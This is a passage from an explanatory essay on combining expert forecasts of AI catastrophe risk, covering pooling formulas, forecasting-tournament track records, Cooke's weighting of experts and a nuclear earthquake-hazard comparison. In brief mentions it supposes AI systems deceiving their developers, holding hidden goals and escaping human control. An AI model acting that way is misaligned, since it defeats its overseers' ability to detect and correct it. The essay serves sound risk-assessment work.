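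The test would need adapting for AI. A $50 prize would be of little use after a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, so a bet on one reveals little about what a person believes. An assessor could instead use a smaller event with an early deadline, such as an AI incident that kills at least 50 people by 2030. If an expert's choices about that event fit no single probability, the assessor should give a wider range for the expert's estimate of a far larger and stranger event, or note that the expert may not have one settled figure.

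### Asking for the inputs instead

An assessor can avoid some of these difficulties by asking experts about the quantities that the probability depends on. For example, the number of criminal groups that will try an attack next year has a true value, so an expert can be unsure about it in the ordinary sense. In the ransomware study, Murray and colleagues asked for a range around every input and used those ranges to calculate one for the final damage. This gave them a measure of each expert's uncertainty about the damage without asking the expert to state it directly.

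Each expert's 50 estimates covered only one kind of attack, and the researchers report that such a study takes skilled people weeks or months. To shorten the task, they didn't ask about steps that were already at least 85% likely to succeed without AI. The average calculated damage lay above the 75th percentile, so a few very bad possibilities accounted for much of it. Murray and colleagues think that asking about these extreme outcomes separately would probably improve the estimates, since people find it hard to allow for them when thinking about an average.

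Experts who don't want to describe a whole distribution can give limits instead, which the assessor combines using probability bounds analysis. Benford and colleagues illustrate this with a contaminant in food. If the chance that a kilogram of the food contains more than 10 milligrams is below 10%, and the chance that a person eats more than 0.2 kilograms a day is below 5%, then the chance that the person takes in more than 2 milligrams a day is below 15%. The calculation doesn't require guessing the shape of the tails. An assessor could combine limits on the number of attacks and the damage per attack in the same way.

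But some steps toward an AI catastrophe are themselves one-off events, such as a system developing goals that conflict with human survival. For these steps, the expert again has to give a probability and a range around it. Asking experts for inputs therefore works best for criminal misuse of AI, where many of the inputs can be counted, and less well for loss of control.

### Measuring disagreement on a logarithmic scale

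An easier remedy, which needs no new answers from anyone, is to calculate the variance of the estimates in powers of ten. On this scale, the five-forecaster panel's estimates have a standard deviation of about 2.2 orders of magnitude, which is clear disagreement. If each member's own range had a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, disagreement would make up 83% of the variance, compared with 13% under the formula for yes-or-no events.

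The scale also changes whose answer contributes most to the disagreement. On a logarithmic scale, the first generalist's 1 in 10 million contributes 61% and the developer's 1 in 5 contributes 24%. On an ordinary scale, the developer contributes 78% and the first generalist 7%. The logarithmic scale is probably better for understanding why experts think so differently, but the ordinary scale is more useful to a government weighing expected deaths.

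Neither scale can show how uncertain each member is if nobody asked them, so the 83% depends entirely on the ranges assumed for them. An assessor needs to ask the members for their ranges before choosing a scale.

### Reporting both

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends something similar for forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. It suggests reporting the dates by which the combined forecast gives a 20% and an 80% chance of arrival, along with how much the experts differed about each. For automation by 2103, for example, the middle half of the experts' answers ran from a 25% chance to a 100% chance, a spread that the combined forecast alone would hide.

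An assessor could do the same for the risk of catastrophe in a table with two rows. Suppose each member of the five-forecaster panel gives a range that they are 95% sure will contain their estimate after another year of study. The first generalist's range covers a factor of 1,000, the second generalist's and the first domain expert's each cover a factor of 100, the second domain expert's covers a factor of 20, and the developer's covers a factor of 10. The table compares the median range with the distance between the experts' central estimates.

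| | Panel A | Panel B | Five-forecaster panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty: top of a typical expert's 95% range ÷ bottom | 10,000 | 6 | 100 |
| Disagreement: highest central estimate ÷ lowest | 1 | 100 | 2 million |

Both rows use ratios, so readers can compare them without knowing what a variance is. On a large panel, the assessor should replace the highest and lowest estimates with, for example, the 90th and 10th percentiles. If the experts gave only single probabilities, the assessor should write "not asked" in the first row. Leaving the row out could lead readers to mistake disagreement between experts for each expert's own uncertainty.

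## Whether the pooling formula decides the band

An assessor who has recorded both each expert's uncertainty and the disagreement among them may still have to publish a single band. If discussion hasn't produced one, the assessor needs a formula to combine the forecasts, and several are in common use. Three of these formulas give three different bands for the five-forecaster panel.

### Three formulas, three bands

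The panel's five estimates add up to 23.4%, so their arithmetic mean is about 4.7%. Their median is 1 in 250, or 0.4%.

To find the geometric mean of odds, the assessor first converts each probability p into odds, p ÷ (1 − p). The developer's 20% becomes 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. Small probabilities are almost equal to their odds. The assessor then multiplies the five odds and takes the fifth root. Averaging the log-odds (the logarithms of the odds) gives the same result and is easier to follow.

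| Panel member | Probability | Odds | Log-odds (powers of ten) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generalist | 0.00001% | 0.0000001 | −7.00 |
| Second generalist | 0.01% | 0.0001 | −4.00 |
| First domain expert | 0.4% | 0.0040 | −2.40 |
| Second domain expert | 3% | 0.0309 | −1.51 |
| Developer | 20% | 0.25 | −0.60 |
| Average | | | −3.10 |

Ten to the power of −3.10 is about 0.0008, so the pooled probability is 0.08%. The mean falls in LL-7, the median in LL-6 and the averaged log-odds in LL-5. The mean is about 60 times the log-odds result, although both use the same five answers and give each person equal weight.

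Changing one answer at a time shows what each result depends on.

| Change | Mean | Median | Averaged log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 0.4% | 0.08% |
| First generalist says 1 in 10,000 | 4.7% | 0.4% | 0.32% |
| First domain expert says 2% | 5.0% | 2% | 0.11% |
| Developer says 40% | 8.7% | 0.4% | 0.096% |
| First generalist says zero | 4.7% | 0.4% | 0% |

The developer's estimate accounts for 85% of the mean, and the two generalists' estimates hardly affect it as long as they stay below 1 in 1,000. Averaging the log-odds instead gives the first generalist the most influence. Changing that generalist's estimate from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000 raises the result fourfold and moves it into the next band.

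An answer of zero has log-odds of minus infinity, so a single zero makes the panel's geometric result zero. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis*, met the same problem when they combined experts' views on US steel. Geometric pooling rules out anything that one expert considers impossible, while arithmetic averaging keeps anything that at least one expert considers possible. An answer of 100% makes the geometric result 100%, and a survey that contains both answers, like the big survey of AI researchers, has no geometric result. Analysts can replace the zero with a made-up number, as they do on charts, but the result depends heavily on the number they choose. If the first generalist said zero, replacing it with 1 in a quadrillion would give a pooled result of 0.002%, and replacing it with 1% would give 0.8%, about 400 times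 as much.

Geometric pooling can also produce an answer that nobody on the panel believes. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020) warn in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* that when experts' distributions barely overlap, geometric pooling can put most of the probability in the gap between them. This happens with Panel B, where some members were sure of 1 in 10,000 and the rest were sure of 1 in 100. Pooling their distributions geometrically gives a narrow peak at 1 in 1,000, a value none of them believes, and the result looks as confident as any single member's distribution.

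### When each formula is right

In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) worked out when each formula gives exactly the right probability, then checked their results with simulations. They mostly considered two sources at a time.

Averaging probabilities is right when one of several alternatives holds and nobody knows which. Suppose a claim about "Cambridge" has a 30% chance of being true if the speaker means the English city and an 80% chance if they mean the one in Massachusetts. If both meanings are equally likely, the claim has a 55% chance of being true. If one meaning is more likely, it should get more weight in the average.

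Multiplying odds is right when the sources have independent evidence about the same thing. Suppose one person studies a photograph and another studies the text that came with it. Both start at 50% and end at 80%, which is odds of 4 to 1. Together their evidence justifies odds of 16 to 1, or 94%, whereas any average of their estimates would be 80%.

If the forecasters didn't start at 50%, the assessor must also correct for their starting odds, which every answer includes but which should count only once. For the five-forecaster panel, this correction matters more than anything else. If all five had started at 1 in 100 and then found independent evidence, the combined probability would be about 1 in 34 million. If they had started at 1 in 1,000, it would be 0.03%, and at 1 in 10,000, 76%. The probability rises because a forecaster who started lower must have found stronger evidence to reach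 20%. Nobody knows what the starting point should be for AI catastrophe, so this formula would be no use here even if the evidence were independent.

Averaging log-odds is right when two people rely on the same evidence, or when they have independent evidence and both exaggerate it by the right amount. Suppose each person has independent evidence that justifies odds of 4 to 1, but overconfidence leads each to report 16 to 1. The average of their log-odds corresponds to 16 to 1, which is what their combined evidence justifies. But the exaggeration has to grow with the number of people. With five people, each would have to report 4 to 1 as 1,024 to 1.

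Shared evidence supports averaging log-odds less than it seems to. Two people who reason correctly from the same evidence will give the same number, so the mean, the median and the log-odds average will all equal that number. If they disagree, at least one has misread the evidence. Averaging log-odds then works well if the errors are random and as likely to be too high as too low.

Real experts usually share some evidence and have some of their own. Tammet and colleagues simulated this by giving each source one shared observation and one private observation, and no single weight on the log-odds gave the right answer. To get the right answer, an assessor would have to know which evidence the experts had in common.

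Averaging everyday probabilities directly gives about the same result as averaging their log-odds. For 30% and 80%, the first method gives 55% and the second gives 57%. The choice of method becomes important when some estimates are close to zero and others aren't.

### Which case AI catastrophe resembles

The estimates alone can't show which formula to use. A reader commenting on *Average probabilities, not log odds* (2021), an essay that argues for the mean, imagines asking ten people for the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say 1 in 100 million and one says 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which would make tickets look like a bargain, while averaging log-odds gives about 1 in 20 million.

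Another reader replies with an example that could produce the same ten answers. Ten people estimate the chance that you will catch, within a year, a virus containing a certain genetic sequence. Nine go by the length of the sequence and say 1 in 100 million. The tenth looks it up, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says 1 in 10. Here the outlier is right. Both formulas give an answer that is too low, but the mean is much closer.

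Much of the disagreement about AI seems to resemble the Cambridge case, because seeing AI as a tool and seeing it as an agent are rival theories. As Keith objected, the average of their probabilities follows from neither theory. But someone who has to act without knowing which theory is right still needs a probability, and the weighted average provides one.

Each theory's weight should be the chance that it is right, and we can't find that chance by counting experts. For this panel, though, the weights have little effect on the band. If the other four members share the remaining weight equally, the average stays above 1%, and so in LL-7, unless the developer's weight falls below about 0.8%. To justify a lower band, an assessor would have to be almost certain that the developer is wrong.

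People within a school of thought probably do share most of their evidence and differ partly by chance, so an assessor could average log-odds within each camp and then average probabilities across the camps. An assessor could do this with the three camps defined earlier by their beliefs about causes. The first generalist, who thinks AI will lack the means to kill so many people, is alone in one camp and stays at 1 in 10 million. The two members who expect protective rules in time average 0.06%, and the two who expect rules to come too late average 8.1%. With equal weights, the three camps average 2.7%. The result falls below 1% only if the assessor gives the most worried camp less than about a 12% chance of being right.

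This seems the most defensible way to get one number from the panel, but it requires the assessor to state a view about which camp is right. The simpler formulas include the same kind of judgement without stating it. Counting all five people equally, for example, gives the most worried camp 40% of the weight.

### What forecasting tournaments show

Averaged log-odds have done well in tournaments where the outcomes are known. Tammet and colleagues cite two studies from 2014 in which researchers improved pooled forecasts by averaging log-odds and multiplying the result by a number above 1. The multiplication, called extremizing, moves the pooled forecast further from 50%. One of the studies, by Ville Satopää and colleagues, used answers from about 1,300 forecasters to 69 geopolitical questions. In that study, averaged log-odds beat both the mean and the median even without extremizing.

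A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* likewise reports that averaging log-odds or taking the median "far outperform" the mean in practice. But the difference was small on about 850 resolved Metaculus questions. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. With recent forecasts weighted more heavily, averaged log-odds scored 0.116, the median 0.121 and the mean 0.122.

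The Metaculus questions also can't show how the formulas perform on very small probabilities, because the site accepted only answers from 1% to 99%. Under that rule, the five-forecaster panel's three lowest estimates would all have become 1%, giving a mean of 5.2% and a log-odds result of 2.3%, both in LL-7. The 60-fold difference between the formulas comes almost entirely from estimates below 1%, which the site didn't allow.

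Extremizing is even less safe to carry over to this question. It corrects for groups whose estimates stay too close to 50%, but nobody starts from 50% on whether a tenth of humanity will die. Multiplying the panel's log odds by 1.5 lowers its estimate from 0.08% to 0.002%, another band down. If people sensibly start from 1 in 10,000 and then adjust too cautiously when they see reasons for concern, the correction should raise the estimate.

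A commenter on the essay gave a better theoretical argument for averaging log-odds. The commenter simulated experts who all watch the same stream of news but stop at random times. Those who watch longest tend to give the most extreme forecasts, so extreme forecasts deserve extra weight, which averaging log-odds gives them. In the simulation, this method beat the mean across a wide range of settings, and by more when the news was more dramatic.

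But an extreme probability isn't always a sign of knowledge. In the essay's example, someone will toss a coin 20 times. One expert gives every sequence the same chance, about 1 in a million. Another gives one particular sequence a 10% chance. The first expert's probability is more extreme, yet that expert is claiming to know nothing about the coin, while the second is claiming to know something remarkable. With AI, sceptics and worried experts start from different assumptions, so each side finds the other's number surprising. No tournament has settled which side is right.

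### Two tests of consistency

A pooling formula should ideally give the same answer whether the assessor pools before or after new evidence arrives, and whether the assessor pools the total risk or pools its parts and adds them up. The only formulas that meet both conditions are those that copy a single panel member's estimates.

Everyone agrees that the warning sign from the discussion of the widest band is 100 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't. If the sign appears, the pooled estimate from averaging log-odds rises from 0.08% to 7.3%, whether the panel members update their estimates first or the assessor updates the pooled figure. The order does matter for the mean, which rises from 4.7% to 40% if the members update first, but to 83% if the assessor updates the pooled figure.

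The essay's view of experts as rival models can explain this. The sign is evidence for the models under which it was likely, so the developer's weight should rise from 20% to about 74%. With the new weights, the average is again 83%. The inconsistency arises only if the assessor keeps weighting all five experts equally after one has predicted the evidence much better than the others.

The test of whether the parts add up to the total favours the mean. Suppose one expert gives a 1% chance of catastrophe through human misuse of AI and 0.01% through loss of control, and another gives the same figures the other way round. If the two causes exclude each other, both experts put the total risk at 1.01%. Averaging their log-odds gives about 0.1% for each cause, or about 0.2% in total. An assessor who averages log-odds could therefore cut the reported risk to about a fifth by splitting the question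 in two, whereas the mean gives 1.01% either way.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* shows the same problem with three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. Three experts each give a different outcome 50% and the other two 25%. Averaging the log-odds gives each outcome 32.5%, which adds up to 97.5%. Taking the median gives each 25%, which adds up to 75%. Some readers suggested scaling the answers so they add up to 100%, but that would raise the first outcome's probability from 32.5% to 33.3% merely because someone had also asked about the other two.

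Tammet and colleagues cite the theorems behind the conflict. Kevin McConway showed in 1981 that, under certain conditions, only weighted averages of probabilities give the same total whether the parts are added before or after pooling. Christian Genest showed in 1984 that geometric pools give the same result whether experts update on shared evidence before or after pooling. Consistent addition is probably more useful to risk assessors who, like Wisakanto and colleagues, build totals from separate scenarios.

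### Whether the mean misleads

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), Alex Bates argues that a mean is misleading when estimates span orders of magnitude. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk to estimate the probability of each of six steps by which an out-of-control AI would permanently disempower humanity, assuming that someone builds AGI. Multiplying the average answers for the six steps gives 18.7%.

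Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one picked a respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps, usually from different people, and multiplied the answers together. More than half of the results were below 3%. The mean of all the results was about 9.7%, but averaging their log-odds gave 1.6%, which Bates presented as the best estimate.

Low results are common because a low probability at any one step makes the whole product small. Six steps at 60% each give 4.7%. Lowering one of them to 10% cuts the product sixfold, to 0.8%, while raising it to 100% only increases the product to 7.8%. A few high results therefore pull the mean far above what most simulations produce.

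Mixing different people's answers, which Murray and colleagues avoided in the ransomware study, exaggerates this effect. When Bates instead multiplied each respondent's own answers, the mean was 17.3%, while averaging log-odds gave 2.3%. The low headline figure therefore comes mostly from the choice of formula. It also depends on Bates's decision to change answers of 0% to 1% and 100% to 99% so that they had usable odds.

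The main reply is that expected loss depends on the mean. Suppose the risk is 0.1% in nine out of ten possible worlds and 50% in the tenth, and a regulator can't tell which world this is. Averaging log-odds gives 0.2%, or 1 in 500. But a regulator who faced many such situations would see a catastrophe in about 1 in 20 of them, which is the mean. If the five members of the panel are equally likely to be right, the expected number of deaths is 4.7% of 800 million, or about 37 million. Using 0.08% would put it at about 630,000.

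Bates's practical advice still holds despite this objection. Bates writes that most interventions that were worth their cost before the essay still are, and that funders should spend much more on finding out whether the risk is high or low. In the example with ten worlds, a study that identified the dangerous one would let the regulator act there and avoid the expense in the other nine. The mean risk of 5.1% can't show how valuable such a study would be, because the mean would be the same if every world had that risk and there were nothing to find out.

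## Whether track records show whose estimate to use

An assessor who gives all five forecasters equal weight is admitting that nobody knows which of them judges best. If superforecasters, AI experts or developers had a clearly better record, the assessor could rely mostly on that group. But the record would have to be much better to change the result, because doubling the weight of the two generalists lowers the panel's average only from 4.7% to 3.3%, which is still in LL-7.

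### The 2022 forecasts three years later

In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. It scores the 2022 participants on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, out of a total of 172. That total presumably counts each deadline of the tournament's 59 questions separately. The 38 questions were about AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons.

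Superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups of participants, enough to move a forecaster from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. Chance could easily explain a gap that small. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

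Both groups badly underestimated AI. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
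| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four, by factors of 2.2 to 3.7. If the four results were independent, multiplying those factors would give odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. But the same surprise, the rapid improvement of language models, produced all four. Together they are probably worth little more than a single result, or odds of between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

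The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. Their better AI forecasts may therefore reflect a general expectation of rapid progress as much as any special understanding.

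Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than picking the better group would have, but the median still did no better than extending the trend.

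The institute divided participants into quarters by their accuracy on 38 short-term questions and compared the quarters' estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero. Skill at short-term questions may not carry over to long-term risk. Or 38 questions may be too few to measure skill, since luck in the scores would weaken any real correlation. In either case, an assessor can't use the scores to decide which risk estimates to trust.

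More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, but for some of them only one of the possible outcomes would be strong evidence about which group forecasts better. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to one.

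### A forecast about mathematics

In a more recent case, from 2025, members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven math problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040. For 2030, the median was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters, according to *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the Forecasting Research Institute's interview with Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel's research.

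On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found it with the company's AI model, Claude, and writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is about 17 million lines of code that a computer can check step by step. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that two organisations behind Lean, the language the proof is written in, endorsed it the next day.

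So an event that the median forecaster had thought 20% likely by 2030 happened four years before that deadline. This is weak evidence that forecasters were still underestimating AI, since about one in five events with a 20% chance should happen. It gives no reason to prefer experts to superforecasters, because the two groups' medians were practically identical. People within each group differed much more. Mayland gave 40% for 2030, twice the superforecasters' median. In a blog post on the panel's results, Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that a quarter of the experts gave at least 81% for 2040 and another quarter gave 30% or less.

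The optimists' forecasts for 2030 may still be judged wrong. As Mayland reads the question, a problem counts as solved only once the Clay Institute accepts the solution, which requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Mayland therefore gave only 2% for 2027, and will be right about that deadline even though the proof already exists. The institute's decision on the Poincaré conjecture, the first of the seven problems to be solved, came seven years after publication, and a similar delay would push the decision on the Riemann hypothesis past 2030.

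The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, calls the Riemann hypothesis the "most classical and compelling" of the problems. But the institute won't award the prize based on a computer check alone, because its rules also require mathematicians to understand the proof, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026). Someone who gave a low probability for 2030 could therefore score well for reasons unrelated to what AI can do.

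### Being wrong about capability

Whether people who underestimated AI also underestimated the danger depends on why their risk estimates were low. Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance that AI will surpass humans by 2050 and a 0.4% chance of catastrophe if it does, for an overall risk of 0.1%. If the forecaster then learns that AI is certain to surpass humans by 2050, the overall estimate rises to 0.4%. To reach 5%, the forecaster would also have to change their mind about what the AI would do and whether people could stop it.

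In the tournament's follow-up survey, the gap between superforecasters and experts also narrowed only modestly when both groups assumed AGI would be developed. The speed of progress matters more for nearer dates, as the 2026 panel's forecasts for 2030 showed.

A wrong forecast about AI capabilities can also be evidence against the reasoning behind it. The sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' project assumed that the world usually changes slowly. That assumption failed for AI benchmarks but worked well for hydrogen plants and carbon capture, which need factories, money and permits. Part of the dispute over catastrophe is whether an AI trying to kill a tenth of humanity would face similar practical obstacles.

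Many forecasters have already adjusted their forecasts. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how important AI will be by 2040. Respondents answered on a scale where credit cards rank 7, electricity 8, agriculture 9 and the rise of humans 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between the groups.

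Superforecasters now expect some milestones sooner than experts do. Their median date for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability is 2028, against 2030 for experts. Their median date for AGI, if it arrives this century, is 2047, against 2050 for experts. Even these newer forecasts may be too slow. Both groups expected AI to manage tasks of about three and a half hours by the end of 2026, but METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes by 8 May, before the survey closed.

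### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

*Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke 2018) describes the mathematician Roger Cooke's "classical model", in which experts answer both the questions the analyst cares about and test questions from the same field. The experts don't know the answers to the test questions, but the analyst does or soon will, so the method doesn't require waiting years for forecasts to resolve. For each quantity, experts give a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile.

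The analyst first scores each expert's statistical accuracy. If a well-calibrated expert gives 90% ranges for ten test questions, about one true value should fall outside its range. The chance that three or more fall outside is 7%, four or more 1%, and five or more 0.2%. The accuracy score is a probability of this kind, although the full calculation also depends on how many true values fall on each side of the expert's median. A second score measures how narrow the ranges are, because an expert can be accurate by giving ranges too wide to be useful.

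An expert's weight is the product of their accuracy and narrowness scores, or zero if their accuracy falls below a cutoff. Accuracy scores on a panel typically differ by several orders of magnitude, while narrowness scores differ by a factor of about three, so an expert can't make up for poor accuracy by giving very narrow ranges.

In one study, nine experts estimated the damage that invasive species do in North America's Great Lakes. All nine were well qualified, but their accuracy scores on 13 test questions ranged from about 1 in a billion to 0.45. A combined forecast that gave weight to only two of them scored 0.93 for accuracy on the same questions, compared with 0.04 for one that weighted all nine equally. The two forecasts gave similar central estimates of the damage, but the equally weighted forecast's ranges were a third wider.

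*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) covers 49 such studies, with 530 experts and 580 test questions. A standard test would reject about three-quarters of the experts as miscalibrated. The researchers calculated weights from 80% of each study's test questions and scored the weighted combination on the rest. It did better than equal weighting in 42 of the 49 studies because its ranges were narrower, although its accuracy was slightly worse.

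They also tested whether some experts had merely been lucky. They shuffled the answers among the members of each panel a thousand times, which should make no difference if the members are equally good. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average accuracy was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions, while chance would produce only two or three such cases. So some people are better at judging their own uncertainty, but reputation doesn't identify them. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which experts' ratings of one another matched experience and publications but not performance.

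Researchers disagree about how much the weights help. Williams and colleagues cite several studies in which equal weights did about as well or only slightly worse. They also cite a calculation that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration takes 1,546 judgements, while most of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed had ten test questions.

With so few questions, the weights can be very unstable. In a study of ice sheets, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights for every possible set of 13 of the 16 test questions. Eight of the 20 experts received weight at least once, and for seven of those the weight ranged from 0 to 100%. On the five-forecaster panel, a shift that large could move the result from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 5.

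### What the test questions would have to be

Test questions should closely resemble the real question. Colson and Cooke warn against general-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, because experts answer them no better than other people do, and their answers don't predict how well they judge their own subject. For AI catastrophe, an assessor might ask about unpublished safety-test results, the number of AI incidents in a forthcoming report, or the time companies take to fix dangerous flaws. The questions would need to cover each disputed step, including how often AI systems deceive their developers, how often the developers notice, and how fast governments respond to accidents.

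Someone might predict all of these well and still misjudge the risk of a catastrophe, because the tests concern present systems and ordinary incidents. Colson and Cooke cite a rule that expert judgement is best suited to things that can be measured in theory but not in practice, such as how poisonous a new substance is to humans, where experts can start from its effects on animals. It is least suited to subjects with no relevant expertise or related measurements, and their example is the behaviour of a god. Criminal misuse of AI is fairly similar to the poison example. Loss of control to a system far more capable than people is harder to place, because results from weaker systems may not carry over.

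The questions also have to be reasonably independent, but with AI, most answers depend partly on how fast the technology improves. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) reports simulations in which a test meant to reject 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68% of them, because one shared surprise made them wrong on many questions at once. If every pair of questions still has a correlation of at least 0.25 after accounting for what the expert knows, no number of questions gives more information than about 15 independent ones. An assessor who wrote 200 questions about AI benchmarks might therefore learn little more than from a dozen unrelated ones.

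### Checking an estimate of 1 in 10,000

The classical model mainly tests the ranges experts give for quantities, but an estimate of catastrophe risk is a single, often tiny, probability. To check such estimates, an assessor would need many events to which the forecaster gave the same small chance. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1 in 10,000 chance to each of several hundred independent events. The table shows the probability that none of them happens, depending on the true chance of each.

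| Number of questions | True chance 1 in 10,000 | True chance 1 in 1,000 | True chance 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 99.6% | 96% | 68% |
| 300 | 97% | 74% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 74% | 5% | Practically 0% |
| 30,000 | 5% | Practically 0% | Practically 0% |

Suppose a forecaster gives each of 300 events a 1 in 10,000 chance. The chance that none of them happens is 97% if the forecasts are right and 74% if they are ten times too low, so that result would favour the correct forecast by only 1.3 to 1. It would be reasonable evidence that the forecasts are not a hundred times too low. Ruling out a tenfold error with similar confidence takes about 3,000 questions, and showing that the true chance is no higher than 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. The 2022 tournament had 172 questions, and forecasters gave most of them much higher probabilities.

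Ordinary accuracy scores barely distinguish between small probabilities. When an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 1% adds 0.0001 to the Brier score, where lower is better, and a forecast of 0.01% adds practically nothing. On the olympiad question, the superforecasters' 2.3% would add about 0.12 more than the experts' 8.6%. Forecasting 1% instead of 0.01% would add that much in total only after about 1,200 events that didn't happen. A forecaster can therefore have an excellent overall score and still be wrong by a factor of 100 about rare events.

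Waiting to see what happens doesn't help much either. The tournament's AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.35%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.01%. If 2030 passes without one, the outcome will favour the superforecasters by odds of only 1.003 to 1. Even with estimates as far apart as the developer's 1 in 5 and the first generalist's 1 in 10 million, the absence of a catastrophe would favour the generalist by only 1.25 to 1.

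Questions about rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from wasp stings, can at least show whether a forecaster handles small numbers sensibly. But a forecaster could answer these accurately and still be wrong about AI.

### What each group has in its favour

Superforecasters have demonstrated skill on questions up to two years ahead, and most don't have careers that depend on whether AI is dangerous. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of earlier evidence, found it unclear whether they beat specialists in the specialists' own fields, and the 2025 accuracy check found the two groups about equal. The superforecasters' record is a good reason to listen to them, but it doesn't justify setting the experts' estimates aside.

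AI experts know how the systems work, which should help them judge, for example, whether a developer would notice a hidden goal. They also forecast the benchmarks better. Self-selection alone doesn't make anyone wrong, so the usual objection, that worried people are overrepresented among AI experts, isn't enough reason to reject their estimates. People who take earthquakes seriously become seismologists, and nobody dismisses their forecasts for that reason. But seismologists can check their forecasts against long records of earthquakes, while AI experts have no record of catastrophes to use in the same way.

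Developers can see systems that the public can't. At the start of 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said the company might be a year and a half away from solving a Millennium Prize Problem. Mayland says this remark influenced his forecast more than anything else, although he had to consider whether it was hype. A rival company produced the Riemann proof only a few months after the date Hassabis had implied. His remark was a better guide than the panel's median, but it is one success picked out with hindsight. Wladawsky-Berger reports that leaders of AI companies also predicted human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, a bolder claim that outsiders will soon be able to check.

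Companies also profit when investors and customers believe that their systems will soon be extraordinary. Inside knowledge of a model's abilities is little help in predicting how governments would respond to an accident, so a developer's information deserves more weight on the early steps towards a catastrophe than on the later ones. To build a proper track record, companies could forecast each new model's safety-test results before running the tests, and give the forecasts to an outside body that would publish them alongside the results.

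## What nuclear and climate assessors did when experts split

Nobody can yet tell from track records whose estimate of AI catastrophe to use. In the late 1980s, officials responsible for US nuclear plants had a similar problem with estimates of earthquake risk, and climate scientists have long disagreed about how much the planet will warm. Assessors in both fields still had to publish official estimates.

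### Two studies of the same earthquakes

Engineers need to know a nuclear plant's seismic hazard, which is the yearly chance that shaking at the site will exceed a given strength. They measure strength as peak ground acceleration, in units of g, the acceleration due to gravity. Large earthquakes are rare in the United States east of the Rocky Mountains, and scientists don't fully understand their causes, so assessors rely heavily on expert judgement to estimate the hazard there.

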